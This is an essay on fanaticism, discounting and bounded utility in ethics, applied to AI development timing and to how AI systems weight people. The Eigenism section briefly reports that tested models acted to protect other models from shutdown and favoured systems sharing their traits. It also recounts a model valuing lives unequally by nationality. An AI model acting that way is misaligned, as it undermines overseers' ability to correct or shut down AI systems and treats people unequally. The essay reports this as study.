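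Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe the trouble this causes for a woman called Lin, who always values two dollars twice as much as one. Lin has a ticket for a St Petersburg game with dollar prizes. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a second game, played with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. The ride there costs only $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had won, and she could have known this before she left.

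Lin prefers the first ticket given any particular result for the second, and she prefers the second given any particular result for the first. Her preferences therefore violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if one option is better than another given every possible answer to some question, it is also better before anyone knows the answer. Standard decision theory already includes this principle for questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for it apply just as well to questions with infinitely many. People who violate it can follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another available plan. They may also give up something of value to avoid information, and reject advice from a friend who shares their values and knows more.

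Russell and Isaacs show that anyone who satisfies the principle can't have an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the one before. A planner who counts every extra life equally, without limit, has such a series and so violates the principle. The principle still allows some things to matter infinitely more than others. A person may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever, but may not have the reverse priorities. Russell and Isaacs find these consequences radical enough to doubt the principle, but admit that "we're not sure what to think."

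### The devil's offer

A gamble can be troubling even if its expected value is finite. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with one that has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. A fair coin has roughly the same chance of landing heads 86 times in a row. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, so donors who maximise expected value would choose it and almost certainly let one person die without saving anyone else.

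Fanaticism is the view that a large enough finite prize can always make a gamble better than a certain option, however good that option is and however small the probability of winning the prize.

Most people want to reject this, but it's hard to say where they should stop. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with a probability of 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

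| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The particular numbers don't matter.

1. Suppose a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Then for every gamble there is a better one that is slightly less likely to pay.
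2. Finitely many slight falls can take the probability from 1 to any positive level, however low.
3. If A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last gamble in the chain is better than the certain prize at the start.

A theory must therefore be reckless, timid or intransitive. Recklessness is Beckstead and Thomas's name for fanaticism. A timid theory denies the supposition in step 1, so at some point no prize is large enough to compensate for a tiny extra risk. An intransitive theory denies step 3. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set that option aside and refer readers to Temkin's work on it.

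They also show that Lin's problem arises for fanatics in general, not only for people who maximise expected value. A fanatic can choose a first prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some certain good, then a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on. A gamble with these prizes at these probabilities is better than each of its outcomes. Fanatics who accept a few very weak further assumptions must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain.

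### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Wilkinson first questions the intuition against long shots, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts that such biases exist but still treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to maximising expected value.

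Suppose you wouldn't give up saving 1,000 people for certain to get a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more, however many. Wilkinson argues that this leads to one of two absurd results. If you would give up saving one person for such a chance, your choice depends on scale alone, because multiplying both sides of an acceptable gamble by 1,000 makes it unacceptable. If you wouldn't give up even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any prize at the lower one. The first result seems easier to accept, since someone might reasonably take more risks when less is at stake.

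He puts most weight on arguments about people we can't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a related argument that uses only simple arithmetic. Suppose a wheel with a million equally likely slots, numbered 0 to 999,999, determines how many happy people live on a distant planet. On Earth you can either create one happy life for certain or create 1,000,001 if the wheel stops at 0. The table gives the total number of lives.

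| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 999,999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant planet alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 999,999 |
| With the certain life | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 1,000,000 |
| With the gamble | 1,000,001 | 1 | 2 | ... | 999,999 |

With the certain life, every total from 1 to 1,000,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The gamble gives the same chances, except that 1,000,001 replaces 1,000,000, so it must be better. If a planet you can't affect is irrelevant to your choice, the gamble is also better without the planet. The same argument works for a wheel with any number of slots, and so for any probability.

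Wilkinson's own version concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. If you are uncertain enough about how much welfare it contained, then for any total you name, a long shot today is more likely than a safe option to bring the welfare of all history to at least that total. But if archaeologists discovered the exact amount, someone who rejects fanaticism would prefer the safe option, or at least not prefer the long shot, whatever the amount was. Until then, they must choose the long shot while knowing that more research would change their mind.

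*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) builds a theory of choice on the same effect. People are required to prefer one option to another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. With enough background uncertainty, this rule gives most of the same ordinary advice as maximising expected value but avoids its worst paradoxes. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks we are uncertain enough about life on other planets for the rule to favour many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion.

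St Petersburg gambles pose a problem for the premise about distant planets. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, considers a gamble W that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives, depending on the number of flips of a dime. Two other gambles, X and Y, also depend on one flip of a penny. If the penny lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap prizes. Taken separately, X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, so W is better than either.

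If distant events are irrelevant, W here and another W far away must be better than X here and Y far away. But X and Y always add up to exactly twice W, so the two pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land. The premise can still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the wheel argument needs it only for those. However, the natural reason for believing the premise, that we can't affect the distant planet, applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

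Russell points out that one can keep the full premise by denying that lives far away can always make up for lives lost here. One of his examples discounts the welfare of successive people in each galaxy exponentially, so no galaxy's value can exceed a fixed limit.

### The ceiling that discounting sets

Discounting over time can limit value in the same way. If at most 10^10 people are alive at any time and δ is 1%, the whole future is worth at most 10^10/δ, or 10^12 life-years. A one-in-10^13 chance of even the best possible future is worth at most a tenth of a life-year, so a sensible planner would not let someone die for it.

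This makes discounting a timid theory. Someone who discounted her own happiness at 1% a year would accept the devil's first three trades and refuse the fourth. After three trades, she has a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. Those years are worth almost exactly 100 years at full weight, so her ticket is worth 99.7 years. The fourth trade would give her a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. The extra 9,000 years are worth less than two days at full weight, so the new ticket is worth only 99.6 years.

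Timid theories can imply extreme caution even when the probabilities are ordinary. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin flip gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You can raise the prize to 10^80 years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. Someone who discounts at 1% a year would refuse, because everything after the first 10^10 years would have practically no value. The philosopher Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, objects that if value over time has a ceiling, there must be a date after which a thousand years of utter happiness are worth less than a Snickers bar today. If the bar is worth one minute of such happiness and δ is 1%, that date is about 1,800 years from now.

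A lower δ makes these results less extreme but raises the limit on how much the future can be worth. A δ low enough to give distant people substantial weight is therefore too low to rule out many long shots. If δ is a millionth of one per cent a year, the future could be worth 10^18 life-years, and the one-in-10^13 chance could be worth 100,000 life-years. To keep that chance below one life-year, δ has to be above 0.1% a year, which gives a life 10,000 years from now less than 0.00005 of its full weight.

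The ceiling also depends on assuming that at most 10^10 people are alive at once. In Newberry's scenario of a Solar System full of digital minds, each century contains 10^23 lives. If that civilisation could be complete within 1,000 years, a one-in-10^13 chance of it would be worth about 45 million life-years even at a 1% annual discount rate. Without any limit on how many people can be alive at once, there is no ceiling. If the winners of a St Petersburg gamble would all live next year, discounting multiplies every prize by 0.99, so the expected total is still infinite.

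### Capping the total or ignoring small chances

Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism without favouring the present could put the ceiling on total value directly. Let V be the number of good life-years in the whole history of the universe. A planner could maximise the expected value of

U(V) = C × (1 − e^(−V/C))

which rises almost one for one with V at first and then levels off at C. This is a bounded utility function. It gives no weight to dates, because only the total matters.

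Another remedy is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived it. The table shows how many life-years three prospects are worth under each remedy, with C at 10^12 and the threshold at one in a billion. The first and third rows assume an otherwise empty universe.

| Prospect | Discounting at 1% | Bounded utility | Ignoring small chances |
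| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million life-years for certain, 3,000 years from now | 10^-7 | 1 million | 1 million |
| A million life-years for certain now, in a universe that already contains 3 × 10^13 | 1 million | 10^-7 | 1 million |
| A one-in-10^13 chance of 10^20 life-years now | 10 million | 0.1 | 0 |

Bounded utility gives little weight to anyone who adds to a total that is already large. If the 10^11 people born so far lived 30 years each on average, history already contains 3 × 10^12 life-years. With C at 10^12, another good year for anyone now alive would have only 5% of the value it would have in an empty universe. Inhabited planets in other galaxies could reduce that value to almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas think it implausible that helping the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could become trivial because things went well elsewhere long ago. Discounting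 avoids this objection, because a good past doesn't lower anyone's weight. Raising C to 10^30 would restore today's people to almost full weight, but a one-in-10^13 chance could then be worth 10^17 life-years.

Bounded utility also favours some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was equally good. If they are right, total value is close to its ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A planner might therefore pass over that benefit for a policy that helps only a few people, and only if an improbable conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. To avoid fanaticism about preventing harm, the planner also needs a limit on how bad the world can be. Near that limit, another million years of torture would hardly matter to the planner's decision, even though the victims would suffer just as much.

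Ignoring small probabilities has a more basic problem, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a planner who listed them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. Even under this version, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

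This rule leaves out people whose lives depend on improbable events, whenever they live. Suppose each of ten billion people can pay $1 for a separate one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a billion lives. Each chance is below the threshold, so everyone who follows the rule keeps the dollar. If everyone paid, there would be a 63% chance of saving at least a billion people. Monton defends ignoring small chances partly by arguing that a person lives only once and makes too few choices to expect a long shot to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this argument is much less convincing in ethics, because what happens in the world depends on the choices of countless people.

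The rule doesn't necessarily exclude small reductions in extinction risk. If humanity already has a 90% chance of surviving, that chance is far above the threshold, and a donation that raises it by 2 × 10^-14 makes a likely outcome slightly more likely. The rule would exclude the donation only if the planner applied the threshold to the chance that the donation determines whether humanity survives. Applied that way, the rule would also exclude most votes in large elections, if each had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding the result.

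## What discounting implies for when to build powerful AI and whom it should count

Making a technology safer often takes time, which delays its benefits. How much the delay matters depends on the discount rate. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out this tradeoff for someone who doesn't discount at all.

Bostrom starts by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 possible lives. If the people were simulations running on computers built around those stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second. Despite these losses, he considers reducing the risk of extinction more important than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do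 now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, while extinction would lose everything. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

Without discounting, if the stars would support the same amount of welfare every year for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. With an annual discount rate δ, a delay of d years multiplies the value of everything afterwards by e^(−δd), so a 1% loss takes a delay of only ten years at a δ of 0.1%, one year at 1%, or four months at 3%.

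These figures assume that the percentage point is net of any danger people face while they wait. At Stern's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel out the whole point even if δ were zero. A delay of ten million years is therefore acceptable only for a civilisation that is almost perfectly safe in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that the future after settlement dwarfs the present. Suppose instead that launching a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise doubles everyone's welfare forever. Launching now gives an expected welfare of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times today's level, so each year of delay loses 0.8 years of present welfare. At a δ of 1%, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2 years of present welfare. That reduction then justifies a delay of up to 2.5 years rather than one.

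### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, called for slower progress in AI so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

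Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

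The table shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to be worthwhile if, as Bostrom assumes, nearly all value comes afterwards. The figures are for a case where success is already likely, and they exclude other dangers during the wait.

| Delay | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 days | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
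| 126 days | 1 in 3 billion | 0.03 points | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| 1 year | 1 in a billion | 0.1 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 point | 9.5 points | 26 points |

At 1%, a 60-day rule is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10% need only believe that four more months of safety work would remove a thirtieth of it. That is a modest requirement, and a planner with a fairly high δ could accept it.

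Critics mostly object that the proposal is too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement.

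The discount rate matters much more for a slowdown of that length. Suppose the risk is 20% and a slowdown would last ten years. At a δ of 0.1%, the slowdown is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 19.2%. At 1%, it has to bring the risk below 11.6%. At 3%, it is never worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would justify waiting only about seven years. People with very different discount rates could therefore agree on Amodei's rule and still disagree about Lifland's.

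### What delay costs people alive now

Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some ethical views give this kind of loss much more weight than the loss of possible future lives. A person-affecting view judges acts by how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Almost any major policy changes who is born later, so in practice this view mainly counts people alive now. Bostrom argued in 2003 that its supporters should care more about speed, since people who die of old age next year won't benefit from advances that take fifty years to arrive.

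This differs from time discounting, though the two can look similar. If someone alive today survived until the year 3400, her happiness in that year would count in full, while a child born in 2100 might not count at all.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects it to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

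The average doesn't show who gains and who loses. By the same calculation, killing 97 of every 100 people for certain and giving the other three 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400). Most people would find that monstrous, and a model that counts it as an improvement leaves out something important.

People can also wait for safety to improve. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. Let Q be how many times better a year of life is after the launch, P the risk of launching now, and k the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. To a survivor, a successful launch is worth L = Q/(m₁ + δ) years of present life. The best time to launch depends on what another year of waiting would gain and lose.

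1. Everyone gets another ordinary year, worth 1.
2. The chance of a successful launch rises by kP, worth kPL.
3. Some people die before the launch and everyone else gets its benefits later, which together cost (m₀ + δ)(1 − P)L.
4. The gains equal the loss when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/Q) / (m₀ + δ + k)

The table shows how long people should wait if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

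| Life after the launch | Risk at the start | Wait with δ = 0 | Wait with δ = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As good as now | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| As good as now | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 20% | 6 months | None |
| Twice as good | 50% | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the top half of the table and shortens it in the bottom half, so a person's impatience alone doesn't determine whether they should want AI sooner. If AI only makes lives longer, someone who discounts cares little about the extra centuries and more about not dying soon. If AI also makes each year better, the same person wants the improvement quickly. At this rate of safety progress, discounting starts to shorten the wait once life after the launch is about 1.23 times as good as now. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, life has to be 3.4 times as good.

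The short waits depend heavily on assuming a constant death rate. With an average of 40 remaining years, that assumption means 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using that rate in the formula, with δ at zero and life no better than before, lowers P* from 19% to 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, people should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months, though the wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years because today's population will die faster as it ages. The case for haste is therefore much weaker than the 97% figure suggests, even for someone who counts only people now alive.

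Häggström criticises *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper often favours moving fast at first, but it also recommends pausing once AGI exists, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of its predecessors. In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety progress speeds up sharply when it arrives. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5% today, 9.4 months if it is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. So a person-affecting planner with a high discount rate can support a pause about as long as the delay from Amodei's rule, or longer.

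Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. Giving them equal weight would change the answer, because a one-in-a-billion cut in risk would then be enough to justify a year's delay.

### When growth itself is dangerous

Bostrom also summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to run it for depends strongly on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

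A simple version shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Each additional year of running the AI raises all later consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worth running until a year of life is worth ten times its consumption. This takes 40 years if η is 1, with a 33% chance that humanity dies out first, and 4.5 years if η is 2, with a 4.4% chance. As Aschenbrenner argued, people become more cautious as they get richer, and this happens much sooner when η is higher.

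δ cancels out of this calculation, as it did when Ord compared a risk of extinction with a permanent loss of welfare. That changes if slower and safer growth would eventually bring the same riches anyway. Stopping the AI then only postpones them, and the lower δ is, the less the postponement matters compared with extinction.

According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't have the diminishing returns of extra consumption, such as a second car.

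### The discount factor in training

An AI that helps people make such decisions may need weights of its own. Many AI systems already learn with a discount rate built into their training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for what it does, and the training method favours behaviour that earns more reward in total. Rewards that come later usually count for less. If γ (gamma) is the weight of each step relative to the one before, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to

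1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

The system effectively looks about 100 steps ahead when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and about 1,000 steps ahead when it is 0.999. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues note in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) that discounting makes an endless task effectively finite and gives the calculations convenient mathematical properties. Developers can use discounting for these reasons without having any view about how much the future matters morally.

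γ also applies to steps rather than years. With γ at 0.99 and steps of one second, a reward an hour from now has a weight of about 2 × 10^-16. With steps of one year, the same γ is an ordinary discount rate of 1%.

The discount factor γ also doesn't determine what a trained system will value. Suppose developers train a language model to give advice on storing nuclear waste, and a grader scores each answer within seconds, even if the advice concerns canisters in the year 12,000. The model can learn to give answers that protect distant people however low γ is, provided graders prefer such answers, and setting γ to 1 won't teach it to do so if graders ignore those people. To find out what a model values, researchers have to test the choices it makes after training.

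In *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper, Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for the set of values that best predicted each model's choices. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose between money now and money later in a way that fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

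Neither result shows that the model discounts distant welfare. Preferring money now reflects a discount rate for goods, which can be high even when δ is zero. The ranking of nationalities is disturbing, but it isn't spatial discounting, and it's hard to say what place a language model would measure distance from. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Another reason for caution is that people's answers in Frederick's survey varied so much with the wording, and a language model's answers could easily do the same.

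### Weighting people by connectedness

In more recent tests that Hendrycks cites, models favoured systems that shared their traits and acted to protect other models from being shut down. This looks more like partiality towards relatives than like any discount for time or distance. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes to build an ethical theory for both people and AIs on partiality of this kind. An agent u should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by connectedness:

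S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is how well individual i is doing, and c_u(i) is the share of the agent's identity that i carries. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks wants weights between these two extremes.

He treats an identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, values and shared projects. In the simplest version, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, so if only two people share a memory, each gets half, and if billions of people speak a language, each gets almost nothing. The table gives some of Hendrycks's estimates for a typical person, with the number of foreign strangers who would together have the same weight.

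| | Weight | Equivalent in foreign strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oneself | 0.577 | 920 billion |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 148 billion |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 111 billion |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 6 billion |
| Colleague | 0.0026 | 4 billion |
| Acquaintance | 0.00011 | 175 million |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10^-12 | 12 |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10^-13 | 1 |

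All 7.8 billion foreign strangers have a combined weight of 0.0049, so the family dog's wellbeing counts more than three quarters as much as that of all of them together. Mogensen thought valuing one of us above 1,710 strangers was too clannish. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, but even if the weights for strangers were multiplied by a million, a person would still outweigh 900,000 foreigners.

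Hendrycks also argues that people have further reasons not to mistreat strangers, since others will blame them if they do and everyone benefits from living among people who can trust each other. These reasons don't apply to anyone who can neither blame the agent nor cooperate with them, which includes everyone in a distant galaxy. Hendrycks suggests that future societies might be able to recreate people from records and would choose those who had behaved well. If he's right, that gives people a reason to please the societies that could recreate them, but not to care about anyone who couldn't.

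Hendrycks thinks connectedness also removes the need for a discount rate. Information degrades as it passes from one mind to the next, he argues, so people a million years away will carry little of anyone's identity. He bases this on the data processing inequality, but that theorem implies only that a chain of copies can't contain more information about the original than the first copy did. It allows perfect copying and gives no yearly rate of loss. An AI that archived exact copies of itself could stay closely connected to them for a million years while having almost no connection to a human stranger today.

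Sharing the credit has one advantage in an infinite universe, because the weights have a finite total however many people exist. If M strangers with nothing distinctive in common with the agent join a population of N, their combined weight is a fixed maximum multiplied by M/(N + M). Hendrycks uses this to show that a vast population of barely happy people can't outweigh a smaller flourishing one. The same formula applies to suffering. With eight billion people already alive, a trillion strangers in agony have 99.2% of the maximum weight. A trillion times as many would have almost exactly 100%, so the outcome would be less than 1% worse. Hendrycks offers a variant in which each victim's severe suffering counts for more, but it doesn't change the effect of the number of victims.

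His practical aim is to make AI safer by having AIs develop long, private relationships with particular people, so that protecting those people becomes part of the AIs' self-preservation. He warns that an AI serving hundreds of millions of users in the same impersonal way would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. But people without a companion AI of their own, many of whom would be among the world's poorest, would have to rely on the concern of other people's companions.

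### One AI serving people with different discount rates

An AI could instead take its weights from the people it serves, who will usually disagree about what the weights should be. Bahmani and colleagues study how an AI should act if it aims to maximise the sum of those people's discounted payoffs.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each would lose $1 million that year instead of earning $3 million, then earn $6 million a year afterward. Alice weights each year two thirds as much as the year before, and Bob weights it one third as much. The table shows what each plan is worth to each of them, in millions of dollars.

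| When the hotel expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but waiting two years gives the highest total. To follow this plan, the AI has to remember how long it has already waited. If it restarted the calculation after two years, it would face the same table and put off the expansion for another two years. It could repeat this forever and end up with the bottom row. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a simple count of the steps taken is always enough to avoid this. They also give an efficient way to find the best plan, as long as no two people's discount factors are extremely close.

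In the long run, the AI does what the most patient person wants and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. This is because everyone else's weights shrink faster, as in Weitzman's argument for the lowest rate. If an AI serves a million people with a δ of 3% and one person with a δ of 0.01%, and each has equally much at stake every year, the patient person outweighs the other million combined after about 460 years.

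That may seem unfair to the majority, and the result depends partly on how the AI compares people. Bahmani and colleagues give everyone's payoff this year the same weight. The AI could instead scale each person's weights to add up to 1 over all time. Bob's preferences would then have more influence, and the best plan would be to expand after three years. The same difficulty arose when averaging over uncertain values of δ, where the answer depended on which life served as the common unit.

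### Dividing the near and the distant

People with different discount rates can also trade. Bahmani and colleagues mention earlier work on repeated games, in which patient players do better by subsidising impatient ones at first in return for cooperation later.

People who discount and people who don't could both gain a great deal, by their own standards, from trading resources on a cosmic scale. The discounters could take most of the resources of the next few centuries, and the others could take most of the distant galaxies. Suppose each side starts with half of both. At a δ of 1%, a galaxy that nobody can settle for 26,000 years is worth almost nothing to a discounter, so she loses very little by giving up her half of the distant galaxies, and she doubles what she has nearby. The other side gives up its half of the next few centuries' resources and gets twice as much of nearly everything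 it cares about.

A deal like this would be hard to enforce. Someone who discounts at 1% a year can give up her claim to galaxies in the year 28,000 without any sacrifice, but people who live closer to that year will discount from their own time and may want the galaxies back. And if people die out this century, no one will settle the galaxies, whoever owns them, so impartial people should bargain for safety before galaxies. At 1% a year, a delay of 126 days reduces the value a discounter places on the future after AI by about a third of one per cent. A slightly larger share of near-term resources could make up for that, and the other side should be very willing to give it to her.

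### A million people now or a trillion far away

Suppose an AI can either save a million people today or send a signal that, if it works, will save a trillion people a million light-years away, a million years from now. All the lives are equally long and good. The table shows how many people alive today the trillion count as, and how likely the signal must be to work before the AI should send it.

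| Weights | The trillion count for | Chance needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 10^12 people | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% a year | 5 × 10^-423 of a person | No chance is enough |
| 1% floor | 10^10 people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Connectedness, at most | 7.8 × 10^9 people | 1 in 7,800 |

With equal weights, the AI should let a million people die for a signal with any chance of success above one in a million. Someone who finds this fanatical may prefer the floor, which raises the required chance to 1 in 10,000. If the AI applied a separate 1% floor to distance and multiplied the two, the trillion people would count as 10^8 and the signal would need a chance above 1 in 100.

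At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the AI should let a trillion people a million light-years away die to spare one person today a moment's discomfort. This assumes that it discounts over the million years a signal traveling at the speed of light would take to reach them. One way to keep discounting consistent with relativity is to measure time along a steady journey from the choice to the benefit. On a journey at the speed of light, no time passes, so the trillion get full weight. The programmer's choice of how the AI measures time would therefore decide whether it saves them, and most programmers wouldn't know they were making that choice.

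Connectedness gives the least definite answer. The table assumes that the trillion together carry as much of the agent's identity as all foreign strangers do today. They would then outweigh a million foreigners by 7,800 to 1. If more than 99.99% of that connection has faded after a million years, the million foreigners outweigh the trillion. Hendrycks expects such people to be alien to us, but he doesn't say how quickly the connection fades.

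The answer also depends on who the million are. The trillion have a combined weight of at most 0.0049, so if the million include the agent's spouse, who has a weight of 0.093, the AI should save the million. This would be true even if a trillion trillion people were waiting for the signal.
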